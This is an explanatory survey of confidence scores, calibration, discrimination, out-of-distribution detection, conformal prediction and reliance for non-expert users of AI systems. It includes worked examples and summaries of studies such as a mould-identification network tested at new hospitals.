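# Uncertainty Estimates for Non-Expert Users of AI Systems: Managing Trust and Detecting Unfamiliar Inputs

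## Confidence scores, calibration and unfamiliar inputs

An uncertainty estimate is any indication of how uncertain a machine-learning model's output is. It may be a percentage beside an answer, a range around a forecast, a set of possible answers or a hedge such as "probably". A confidence score is one type of uncertainty estimate, a number or label that a system attaches to a single output to show how likely it is to be right.

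Confidence scores and warnings about unfamiliar inputs matter most to people who cannot judge the output for themselves. Suppose someone uploads a photograph of a rash and gets back only the name of a skin condition. The user has no training in dermatology and no record of how the system did on similar photographs. To decide whether to give the answer any weight, they need to know how confident the system is, whether its confidence tracks its accuracy, and whether its training covered this kind of photograph. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that the need for such signals grows as models improve, because more sophisticated outputs are harder for users to verify.

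### From raw outputs to a percentage

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. For every class its last layer computes a raw number, the logit, which can be positive or negative and has no upper limit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. With K classes and logits z₁ to z_K, the probability of class k is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

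A network that sorts animal photographs might give one picture logits of 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0.1 for fox. The softmax function takes their exponentials, about 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, and divides each by their sum to give probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The system answers "cat" and will often display 66% as its confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, describe this largest softmax probability as the typical source of a classifier's confidence. It is convenient because the network already computes it and it lies between 0 and 1. Training also pushes up the probability of the correct class, so a high value ought to go with a right answer.

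However, the formula doesn't guarantee that predictions scored at 66% will be right two times in three. Doubling all three logits leaves the answer unchanged but raises the score for "cat" to 86%. Training sets the scale of the logits and tends to inflate it. Guo and colleagues explain that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still reduce the loss (the error measure it minimises) by raising the confidence of the predictions.

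Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits. The probabilities also always sum to 1 over the classes the model was given. If those classes are cat, dog and fox, the model must divide all the probability among them, even for a photograph of a bus.

Language models also use softmax, but it gives the probability of each possible next piece of text, not the probability that a statement is true. Developers therefore often estimate confidence in other ways. They can prompt the model to state a percentage, or sample several answers to the same question and count how many agree. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) warns that self-reported percentages are often on the wrong scale and that agreement counts come in coarse steps. The same measures apply to the scores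 from both methods.

### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be right. In symbols, with Ŷ for the predicted class, Y for the true class and P̂ for the confidence, perfect calibration means that

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

To check calibration on real data, an evaluator sorts predictions into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its confidence. Points on the diagonal show perfect calibration, points below it show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence. In the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) considers overconfidence worse than underconfidence because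 it gives a false sense of security.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, boils the diagram down to one number. It is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here n is the number of predictions, M the number of bins and |B_m| the number of predictions in bin m. Suppose that a system makes 50 predictions at 0.9 confidence, of which 40 are right (80%), and 50 at 0.6 confidence, of which 30 are right (60%). Then

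$$\text{ECE} = \tfrac{50}{100}\,|0.80 - 0.90| + \tfrac{50}{100}\,|0.60 - 0.60| = 0.05$$

An error of 0.05 understates the problem for users because all of it comes from the high-confidence answers, which they have most reason to accept and where the gap is 0.10. The error also doesn't show whether the system is overconfident or underconfident, since being off by the same amount in either direction gives the same score.

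Guo and colleagues measured miscalibration on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, by comparing an old five-layer network with a 110-layer one from the 2010s. The old network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The newer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. They also found that a simple fix, temperature scaling, worked on most of their datasets. It divides all the logits by one constant, chosen on examples kept out of training, which lowers an overconfident network's percentages without changing its answers. The method assumes that later inputs come from the same distribution as those examples.

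Calibration is a property of a set of predictions, as Valdenegro-Toro stresses, and nobody can measure it on a single prediction. A confidence score of 90% describes a set of answers, so whether it applies to the photograph of the rash depends on whether that photograph is similar to the ones behind those answers.

### Discrimination

Discrimination is how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of the scores' actual values. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Ties count half, as *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) specifies, so a score that never varies gets exactly 0.5.

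The 100 predictions in the worked example include 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, which makes 2,100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher score in 800 pairs, and the two scores tie in another 1,000. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (800 + 500) / 2,100, or about 0.62. In the table, the 100 answers stay the same and only the scores change. ECE is computed by grouping answers that share a score.

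| Scores on the same 100 answers | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on the first fifty, 0.6 on the rest | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| 0.8 on the first fifty, 0.6 on the rest | 0 | 0.62 |
| 0.7 on every answer | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 on each right answer, 0.98 on each wrong one | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Lowering scores of 0.9 to 0.8 corrects calibration but doesn't improve discrimination. A score of 0.7 for every answer is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help users decide which answers to check. The scores in the last row perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones, but a user who reads them as the chance that an answer is right will accept thirty wrong answers scored at 98%.

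Some real systems are well calibrated but discriminate poorly, and others do the reverse. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) evaluated detectors for an uncommon kind of failure in language models, a conflict over facts that change with time. The detectors had an ECE below 0.02, which looks excellent, but an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.66, which is close to guessing. A detector can get such a result by giving every query roughly the average failure rate. The reverse is familiar in medicine, where a model may rank patients correctly by risk but overstate the risk for all of them. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) cites a review in which discrimination was reported for 63% of models and calibration for only 36%.

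Poor discrimination is harder to fix than poor calibration. A developer can relabel 0.9 as 0.8, but relabelling that keeps the scores in the same order won't make them better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Poor discrimination also means that a model that abstains, withholding answers when its confidence is too low, loses more of its correct answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong 25% of the time and had an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce its errors to 5% by abstaining, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it became negligible only from 0.95 upward.

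### Noise and ignorance

A low confidence score can have two causes. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more data of the same kind does not reduce it. Someone who measures a table twenty times with a ruler gets slightly different readings, and further readings will vary just as much. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. A classifier trained on 100 photographs of dogs and one of a cat will do badly on cats, and more cat photographs would help.

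*I Find Your Lack of Uncertainty in Computer Vision Disturbing* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) shows both kinds of uncertainty with a sine curve. The training data are noisy points along the curve for inputs x between −π and π, and the amount of noise varies across that range. An ordinary network learns to output one number for each x. Its predictions follow the curve inside the training range and go wrong outside it, but the prediction at x = 2π looks as definite as the one at x = 1.

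The alternative in the paper is an ensemble, a group of networks that learn from the same data but start from different random settings. Each network m outputs a prediction μ_m(x) and an estimate of the noise, the variance σ²_m(x). For M networks with average prediction μ̄(x), the total variance splits into two terms:

$$\sigma^2(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma_m^2(x) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \bigl(\mu_m(x) - \bar{\mu}(x)\bigr)^2$$

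The first term is the average noise estimate, which represents aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the disagreement among the networks, which represents epistemic uncertainty. Between −π and π, the training points keep the networks' curves close together, and the uncertainty band around the prediction widens and narrows with the noise. Outside that range, there are no data to constrain the curves, and the band grows.

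The two kinds call for different responses from the user. If the photograph of the rash is too blurred to identify the condition, a dermatologist may not be able to identify it from the same picture either, and the user needs a sharper one. But if the condition was missing from the training data, a dermatologist may recognise it at once.

Whether more data reduces epistemic uncertainty depends on where the data come from, as Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. This complicates a common definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data removes. In Young's construction, a hidden coin flip fixes the answer at one location, but every training example comes from another location, where the labels are unrelated to the coin. Adding more of these examples never helps, while a single observation at the first location removes all the doubt. Similarly,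 in the sine curve example, a million more points between −π and π would barely improve a network's predictions at 2π, but a handful of points there would help a good deal.

Young also shows that disagreement within an ensemble can shrink to zero while real uncertainty remains, or can reflect little more than the random settings at the start of training. The widening band is therefore a useful warning, but not a guaranteed one. Researchers also disagree about where the border between the two kinds of uncertainty lies. *Position* (2025) describes one school that counts the error of an overly simple model as aleatoric, and another that does not, because a better model would remove it.

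### Unfamiliar inputs

The query at 2π is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, one that differs materially from the data on which the model was trained. Distribution shift is a change between the training data and the data the system receives in use. A single odd photograph is an OOD input, whereas a clinic's new camera may shift every photograph the clinic takes from then on. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes such shifts as the norm and gives as examples scans from different hospitals and speech in different accents. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that then has to work at night. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues, 2021) notes that weather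 alone can cause a shift, because plants look very different after rain than after a drought.

Covariate shift is a change in how inputs look, where the right answer is still one the model can give. A classifier that learned dogs from photographs may fail on drawings of dogs, but "dog" is still a possible output. Under semantic shift, the right answer is missing from the list, so every possible output is wrong. This happens when a classifier for cats and dogs receives a picture of an aeroplane. A third kind, label shift, is a change in how often each outcome goes with the same inputs. In the lecture notes, Valdenegro-Toro gives the example of a mosquito bite, which is a minor matter on a European holiday but a possible sign of malaria in parts of Africa.

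Inputs can be unfamiliar to different degrees, so researchers distinguish near out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, such as a breed missing from a dog classifier's training set, from far OOD inputs, such as a house. Near OOD inputs are harder to detect, and lay users are probably also less likely to notice them unaided.

Unfamiliar inputs sometimes receive low confidence scores, but not always, so the score alone is not a reliable way to detect them. Li and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about which label to assign from uncertainty about whether the input belongs to the training distribution. A smudged photograph of an animal that could be a cat or a small dog is an ordinary input with an uncertain label. An aeroplane is an unfamiliar input for a network trained on cats and dogs, but the network may still confidently label it "cat" if the image happens to share the features it uses to tell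 cats from dogs.

Valdenegro-Toro reproduces a case from Borszukovszki and colleagues (2025), who gave Claude, Anthropic's AI model, a photograph of a bridge in Kyoto at increasing levels of blur and asked where it was taken. Claude named the bridge when shown the original, but answered Lake Como in Italy when the blur was heavy. Its stated confidence stayed between 60% and 90% across all six versions.

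Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection methods aim to flag unfamiliar inputs. Researchers usually grade these methods by AUROC too, but here it measures the chance that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher strangeness score than a random familiar one. A high AUROC on this task is not evidence that a method would also get a high AUROC for detecting wrong answers.

### Reliance, and who counts as a non-expert

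The measures so far describe only the system, and a signal can score well on all of them without changing what users do. For users, the outcome that matters is appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overreliance is following it when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, distinguishes all three from trust. Trust is an attitude, which researchers commonly measure by asking people, whereas reliance is behaviour, which they can observe. The two can differ, since a person may distrust a system but have to use it anyway.

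Users can be accurate even when they rely on a system poorly. If a system is right 90% of the time, a user who accepts all its answers will also be right 90% of the time, but will overrely on it whenever it is wrong. Agreement with the system is also weak evidence of reliance, because the person might have given the same answer alone. Most of the experiments in the review therefore used a sequential design, in which participants typically commit to an answer before they receive the system's advice and may then change it.

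Twenty of those 22 experiments used novices, a term that can mean different things. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) treats knowledge of the subject, of data analysis and of AI as separate, so a person can have a lot of one and little of another. Other papers use such terms more loosely. *Actionable AI* (2025) describes non-expert end users as people with little or no knowledge of machine learning, but also contrasts doctors, as experts, with patients. Díaz and Smith (2024) reviewed 112 machine-learning papers for *What Makes An Expert?* and found that the papers often did not define "expert".

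For uncertainty estimates, a non-expert user is anyone who lacks knowledge of machine learning. This includes members of the public, as well as nurses or biologists who know their field thoroughly but have never had reason to learn how a model produces its percentages. These users may not know that 90% is an average over some test set, or that a classifier may have no way to answer "none of these". A nurse can at least check the model's answer against the patient, while a member of the public often has only the score.

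## What a confidence score lets a user decide, in theory

Someone who can't check an answer can still compare what it would be worth if right with what it would cost if wrong. Suppose that following a right answer gains g, following a wrong one loses l, and ignoring the answer scores 0. If the answer has probability p of being right, following it is worth on average

$$p\,g - (1-p)\,l$$

which is above zero exactly when

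$$p > \frac{l}{l+g}$$

The user should rely on the answer only when its confidence score is above l/(l+g), where l is the loss from a wrong answer and g is the gain from a right one. The threshold is 0.5 when the loss equals the gain and 0.9 when the loss is nine times the gain.

### One hundred answers

A calibrated system might give 60 answers at 0.95 confidence, of which 57 are right, and 40 at 0.6, of which 24 are right. If each right answer gains the user g = 1 and each wrong one loses l = 9, a user who follows all 100 answers gets 81 right and 19 wrong, for a total of 81 − 171 = −90. The table shows the results for a user who follows only the answers that meet the 0.9 threshold. The answers are the same in every row, and only the confidence scores differ.

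| Scores shown | Answers the user follows | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 on sixty, 0.6 on forty | the sixty | 57 | 3 | +30 |
| 0.95 on every answer | all | 81 | 19 | −90 |
| 0.81 on every answer | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.85 on sixty, 0.5 on forty | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second system is overconfident, so the user follows answers they should reject. The third is calibrated but doesn't discriminate, so the user misses the sixty answers worth following. The fourth separates the two groups of answers as well as the first does, but its scores are too low, so the user rejects the good answers. To use the rule well, a user needs scores that are calibrated and that discriminate between the two groups.

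*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that calibrated scores also suit users with different stakes. If a mistake loses only 1 point, the threshold falls to 0.5, and even the answers at 0.6 are worth following. A user who follows all 100 answers then scores 62 points, compared with 54 for following only the sixty more confident ones.

Ignoring the answer usually has a downside, however. The person with the rash may have to wait for a doctor's appointment. If the alternative is worth v instead of 0, the threshold becomes (l + v)/(l + g), so an appointment whose time and trouble count as a loss of 1 (v = −1) lowers it from 0.9 to 0.8. With the system that always shows 0.81, the user now follows every answer, for a total of −90, slightly better than the −100 from 100 appointments. With the first system's scores, the user follows sixty answers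 and sees a doctor about the other forty, for a total of −10.

### Letting the system abstain

A developer can apply the threshold on the user's behalf, so that the system abstains when its confidence is below it. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a paper on identifying molecules, describes such a system by its coverage, the share of cases it answers, and its selective risk, the average loss on those cases. If every error counts as 1, selective risk is the error rate on the answered cases. In the example, answering everything gives 100% coverage and a 19% error rate. A threshold of 0.9 cuts coverage to 60% and the error rate to 5%, but it withholds 24 correct answers. An expert can review the withheld answers.

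*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) traces this idea to a 1957 result by Chow, in which abstaining carries a fixed penalty and the best policy is to answer only above a confidence threshold. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one and c for abstaining, the formula above gives a threshold of 1 − c.

But a threshold built into the system is the same for everyone, even though the stakes differ. Someone who is curious about a rash can tolerate more errors than someone deciding whether to skip an appointment. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that tests of language models state the threshold in each question. The model should answer only if its confidence exceeds t, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). For t = 0.9 the penalty is 9, as in the example. Most tests don't work this way. Nine of the ten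 popular ones the paper lists give no credit for "I don't know", so a model always does at least as well by guessing.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to follow a confidence threshold that the user sets in the prompt. An earlier attempt had used the same penalties for wrong answers, but the model's behaviour hardly changed with the threshold. The paper attributes this to a step that rescales the rewards within each group of sampled answers. When a group contained only right and wrong answers, the rescaled rewards were the same whether the penalty was 1 or 9. Removing that step, and making another change to keep large penalties from destabilising training, made the model respond to the threshold. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, a small model's abstention rate across eight benchmarks rose from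 about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%.

This gives the user real control, but 81% is well short of the 90% requested. With the stakes in the example, a user who trusted the target would lose an average of 0.9 points per answer. The mathematics guarantees the target only if the model correctly estimates its chance of being right.

### Sets of possible answers

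Instead of withholding an uncertain answer, a system can give several. Conformal prediction is a method for choosing how many, with a guarantee about how often the right answer is among them. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the commonest version. For a classifier and a target of 90%, it works as follows:

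1. The developer sets aside about 500 labelled examples that the model never saw in training. These are the calibration cases.
2. For each one, the developer computes 1 minus the softmax probability that the model gave to the true class. A high result means that the model did badly.
3. The developer sorts the 500 results from lowest to highest and takes the 451st as the cut-off. The rank is 90% of 501, rounded up.
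4. For a new input, the system lists every class for which 1 minus the probability is no higher than the cut-off.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.80, so a class needs a probability of at least 0.20 to be included in the set. The animal photograph with probabilities of 0.66 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.10 for fox would get the set {cat, dog}. A clearer picture might get {cat} alone.

The guarantee comes from an argument about ranks. If the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, its result is equally likely to land at any of the 501 places in the combined ranking. The set includes the true class whenever the result lands in the first 451, which has a probability of 451/501, or just over 90%. The argument doesn't depend on the model's quality, so the method would reach 90% even if the probabilities were little better than noise, but the sets would be too large or too arbitrary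 to be useful.

The argument requires new cases to resemble the calibration cases, though the training data can be different. The technical condition is exchangeability, which means that the calibration cases and the new case are equally likely to have come in any order. If a clinic buys a new camera and the model then gives lower probabilities to the true conditions, the new results will cluster near the top of the ranking, and the sets will miss the true condition more often than the stated error rate. Ordinary confidence scores can lose their calibration under distribution shift for the same reason.

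Like calibration, the 90% is an average over many cases and may not hold for the particular set a user sees. Hullman and colleagues found papers that mistakenly call such sets "personalized". Suppose half of a system's sets contain a single label, which is right 84% of the time, and the other half are longer and contain the right label 96% of the time. Coverage is 90% overall, but a user who follows the single-label answers because they look certain will lose an average of 0.6 points on each at the stakes above.

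Even a user who understands the guarantee may not know what to do with a set. The user can apply the threshold rule directly to a calibrated probability, but a set of two conditions doesn't show which is more likely. Hullman and colleagues describe several ways people might use a set, such as checking whether it includes their own guess or considering only the listed options. They find no single best procedure for a user who wants the best average result, but there is one for a cautious user, which is to prepare for the worst condition in the set. If the set contains psoriasis and melanoma, that means acting as if the condition might be melanoma.

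### Good averages and bad subgroups

A confidence score can also be accurate on average but too high for one group of people. Suppose 50 of the 60 answers at 0.95 confidence concern adults and 10 concern children. If all 50 answers for adults are right but only 7 of the 10 for children are, 57 of the 60 are right and the score is perfectly calibrated overall. Following the answers gains 50 points for the adults and loses 20 for the children. A parent who sees 95% cannot tell from the score that only 70% of the answers for children are right.

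Gaps like this occur in practice. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports that the language model LLaMA3 had an average expected calibration error of 4.6% in English and 23.1% in other languages. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audits forecasts of Alzheimer's disease markers that use conformal prediction to put a band around each forecast. The bands covered the intended share of outcomes overall, but with standard methods they covered too few for the highest-risk subgroup in 57 of 68 combinations of subgroup, forecasting model and target. In one cohort, bands meant to cover 90% of outcomes covered 82.5% for the patients with the most severe symptoms. That figure is based on only 40 visits, but across the audit the shortfall for groups at high clinical risk averaged 6.1 percentage points.

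The audit identifies two causes. The first is that some groups are harder to predict, so a band wide enough for most patients is too narrow for them, however much data the developer collects. The second is rarity, which limits how well calibrating each group separately can work. With n calibration cases from a group, a finite band can guarantee coverage of at most n/(n + 1), so four patients allow a guarantee of at most 80%, and a 95% guarantee needs at least nineteen. For people with two copies of a high-risk gene variant, separate calibration at a 95% target reduced coverage from 96% to 58%. Zhong and colleagues restored the target coverage for nearly every high-risk group by combining separate calibration with pooled data and a minimum width. For the patients with the most severe symptoms, the repaired 90% band was about twice as wide as the original.

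*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) proves that, without assumptions about the data, any guarantee for every group above a given size requires prediction ranges too wide to be informative. A guarantee for a suitably restricted list of groups is possible. For confidence scores, the corresponding property is multicalibration, which is calibration within each group on a list, even where the groups overlap. If medical questions are on the list, as in an example from *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026), a user can trust the scores on average across medical questions. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025), a paper largely from Meta, gives three reasons why companies have made little use of such methods: someone has to write the list, the methods scale poorly, and they may worsen other measures of performance.

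### When the user knows something the model does not

The threshold rule assumes that the score is the user's only evidence. But the person with the rash also knows that it itches and that it appeared after a hike, which the photograph doesn't show. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that when users have such private information, applying a threshold to even a perfectly calibrated score can fail to give the best decisions.

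In one model of AI-assisted decisions, a person makes a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to give a treatment. The person first forms their own confidence that the treatment will help and then sees the AI's. The person counts as rational if higher confidence, whether their own or the AI's, never makes them less willing to treat. There are infinitely many situations in which nobody who behaves this way can decide optimally.

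Their smallest construction has six equally common combinations of the two confidence levels. With chances of 20% and 80% filled in for illustration, the treatment helps this often:

| Doctor's own confidence | AI shows 40% | AI shows 50% | AI shows 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | does not occur | does not occur |
| Medium | 20% | 80% | does not occur |
| High | 80% | 20% | 80% |

The AI is perfectly calibrated, since each column averages to the figure at its top. The doctor's confidence is also informative, because the treatment helps 20%, 50% and 60% of patients when that confidence is low, medium and high. In the middle column, where the AI shows 50%, the doctor should treat if their own confidence is medium and hold back if it is high. A doctor who becomes more willing to treat as their confidence rises can't do both. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best such doctor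 makes the right decision 70% of the time, while a doctor who knew the whole table would reach 80%. Using only the AI's confidence or only the doctor's gives the right decision 60% of the time.

"Rational" has a narrow meaning here, since a fully informed doctor would break the rule without being irrational. The theorem shows only that such situations exist, not that they are common. How much it matters in practice depends on whether people do treat higher confidence as a stronger reason to act, and on how often real scores conflict with private information in this way.

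Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez then give a condition that rules the problem out. With h for the person's confidence, b for the AI's and Y = 1 for a treatment that helps, the two are perfectly aligned if

$$P(Y=1 \mid h, b) \le P(Y=1 \mid h', b') \quad \text{whenever } h \le h' \text{ and } b \le b'$$

If the AI's confidence and the person's confidence are both at least as high in one case as in another, the treatment must be at least as likely to help in the first case. Under this condition, some optimal policy follows higher confidence, and small violations make decisions only slightly worse. A developer can achieve this alignment by calibrating the AI's score separately for each level of the person's own confidence. In the table, the AI would then show 20% or 80% in every cell, and a doctor who followed it would be right 80% of the time. However, the system has to learn how confident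 the user is before it displays anything.

They also looked for the pattern in existing data on four tasks, with 15,063 predictions by 471 people. Seeing the AI's confidence improved people's judgements in all four. But people using the AI beat the AI alone only at recognising cities from photographs, the task with the best alignment. The tasks differed in many other ways, so the researchers called for an experiment that varied alignment within a single task.

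### A test with playing cards

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, ran that experiment as an online card game with 703 participants. About 100 played in each of four groups, and the other 302 supplied data for recalibrating the AI. In each of 24 rounds, the computer drew one card from a pile of 65 red and black cards. Participants saw 21 cards from the pile, stated how confident they were that the drawn card was red, and guessed its colour. They then saw the AI's confidence and could revise their own confidence and guess. Each point won was worth £0.12.

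The AI was calibrated by design because each of its percentages applied to two piles, one redder than the percentage and one less red by the same amount. The researchers controlled alignment through the 21 visible cards, which were the participant's private information. In the low-alignment group, samples tended to include too few red cards from the redder pile and too many from the other. A second group saw samples that exaggerated the true difference between the piles, and a third saw unbiased samples. The fourth group saw the same misleading samples as the first, but the researchers had recalibrated its AI's scores for each level of participants' confidence.

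The maximum alignment error is the largest drop in the chance of red where the condition requires no drop. It was 0.20 in the low-alignment group, 0.10 with exaggerated samples, 0.06 with unbiased samples and 0.12 after recalibration. When participants' first guess was not the pile's more common colour, they ended on the more common colour at least 15 percentage points more often in the two well-aligned groups than in the low-alignment group. Of these three groups, the low-alignment group had the lowest measured calibration error, so better calibration can't explain the difference.

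The 15 points can't be attributed to better scores alone, because these groups saw different cards and so differed in the quality of their own evidence as well as in alignment. Comparing only rounds with a wrong first guess reduces that problem but doesn't remove it. The comparison between the first and fourth groups is cleaner, because their cards were equally misleading and only the AI's scores differed. The gain there was about 2 points, and the evidence for it was strong when the first guess had been right and weak when it had been wrong.

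Alignment may also make good decisions easier to learn. With four levels of personal confidence and twelve AI percentages, as in the card game, a player without alignment may have to learn the best choice for 48 combinations. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) proves that under perfect alignment four thresholds are enough, one for each level of personal confidence. Without alignment, the total loss from learning over T decisions, with H personal levels and B AI levels, must grow at least in proportion to √(HBT) in the worst case. With alignment, a simple algorithm keeps it to the order of √(HT log T), however many percentages the AI can show.

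### What the theory assumes about people

That proof assumes that the user makes many similar decisions and learns the outcome of each. A nurse might come close to this, but someone who asks once about a rash and never finds out what it was has no outcome to learn from.

The threshold rule makes the stronger assumptions that a user who sees 90% believes that figure, can say how much worse a mistake would be than a missed opportunity, and bases the decision on both. Only experiments can show whether people respond to scores this way. In the card game, participants guessed red more often as their own confidence and the AI's rose, which supports one part of the theory. But this pattern held on average, so some participants may have ignored the score and others may have copied it.

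The theory also treats the user's own judgement as fixed, although people may learn from the scores they see. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes an experiment in which 300 novices judged how likely it was that images of white blood cells were cancerous. They practised with an AI that was 94% accurate and then worked without it. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy, another saw well-calibrated probabilities, and a third saw only its answers. Only the first group became better calibrated, with its calibration error on one standard measure falling from 0.063 to 0.041. Accuracy rose by about three or four percentage points in all three groups, so the first group differed in giving less extreme probabilities than before, rather than in learning to recognise the cells better than the other groups.

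## Tests of whether models recognise unfamiliar inputs

A user can apply the threshold rule only if confidence scores match the system's accuracy, and in tests they often don't. Guo and colleagues measured a range of networks that classify images and documents. Expected calibration error was typically between 4% and 10%, and a 110-layer network reached 16.53% on CIFAR-100. Deeper and wider networks had larger calibration errors. Late in one network's training, its error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while its calibration got worse.

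These networks date from 2017 or earlier, so the finding doesn't prove that every later model is overconfident. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), which examines newer families of models, notes that other studies have confirmed some of the results.

### Temperature scaling on familiar data

In the formula for temperature scaling, the constant that divides every logit is the temperature, T:

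$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a higher one pulls them closer together. For the animal photograph with logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, a temperature of 2 lowers the probability of "cat" from 66% to 50%, but "cat" remains the answer because the logits stay in the same order. The developer chooses the temperature that makes the true labels of the held-out examples most probable.

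On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling, which adjusts a network's confidence using a single fitted number, reduced a 110-layer network's calibration error from 16.53% to 1.26%. A more flexible method, which fits a matrix of numbers, raised the error to 25.49% because it fitted the quirks of the held-out examples. Since a single number was enough, the network's overconfidence must have been fairly uniform across those images.

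### Calibration when the inputs change

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested what happens to calibration when inputs no longer resemble the training data. They took test images from CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) and applied 16 types of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each. Accuracy fell as the distortions grew stronger, but confidence did not fall equally fast, which made the confidence scores less useful. Temperature scaling gave low calibration error under mild distortion, but the error rose significantly as the distortion increased.

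Ensembles of ten networks held up best, and five networks gave most of the benefit. A single network with twice as many filters (the units that detect visual patterns) did no better than the original under medium or strong distortion, so size alone didn't explain the ensemble's advantage. Dropout sampling, which runs one network several times with different random parts switched off, also tended to beat temperature scaling.

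Ovadia and colleagues also trained networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and tested them on images from a collection that contained no digits. Every answer was bound to be wrong, yet most methods gave high confidence.

Valdenegro-Toro reproduces the distortion results in the 2026 lecture notes, where calibration error again rises with severity for every method and rises least for ensembles. Valdenegro-Toro concludes that under severe shift, confidence no longer indicates accuracy. Claude's confidence stayed at 60% or more as its answers about the blurred photograph of the Kyoto bridge went wrong. This suggests that newer models have the problem too, though it is only one photograph.

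### A mould identifier at new hospitals

Artificial distortions may not resemble the changes a system encounters in use. *Morphologic identification of clinically encountered moulds using a residual neural network* (Jing, Yin and colleagues, 2022) tested a system on real changes. Their network identifies nine groups of mould from microscope images and is meant for hospitals without a specialist, where staff may be unable to check its answers. The researchers labelled answers above 90% confidence "credible".

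The network learned from 99,117 images taken by an automatic scanner. The original test set came from the same image database. For a second set, staff at Peking Union Medical College Hospital captured images by hand, and a third set came from five other hospitals. All three sets contained the nine groups the network had learned, so a right answer was always possible. The last two columns separate answers given with more than 90% confidence from the rest.

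| Test set | Images | Share above 90% confidence | Accuracy above 90% | Accuracy of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,253 | 82% | 98.44% (1,011 of 1,027) | 85% |
| Peking Union, by hand | 729 | 41% | 93.00% (279 of 300) | 52% |
| Five other hospitals | 497 | 26% | 68.46% (89 of 130) | 39% |

High-confidence answers were rarer at the other hospitals but still right much more often than the rest, so the score was still partly useful. But answers with confidence above 90% were no longer right at least 90% of the time. With only 130 such answers, chance could move the result by about eight percentage points either way, far too little to explain the drop.

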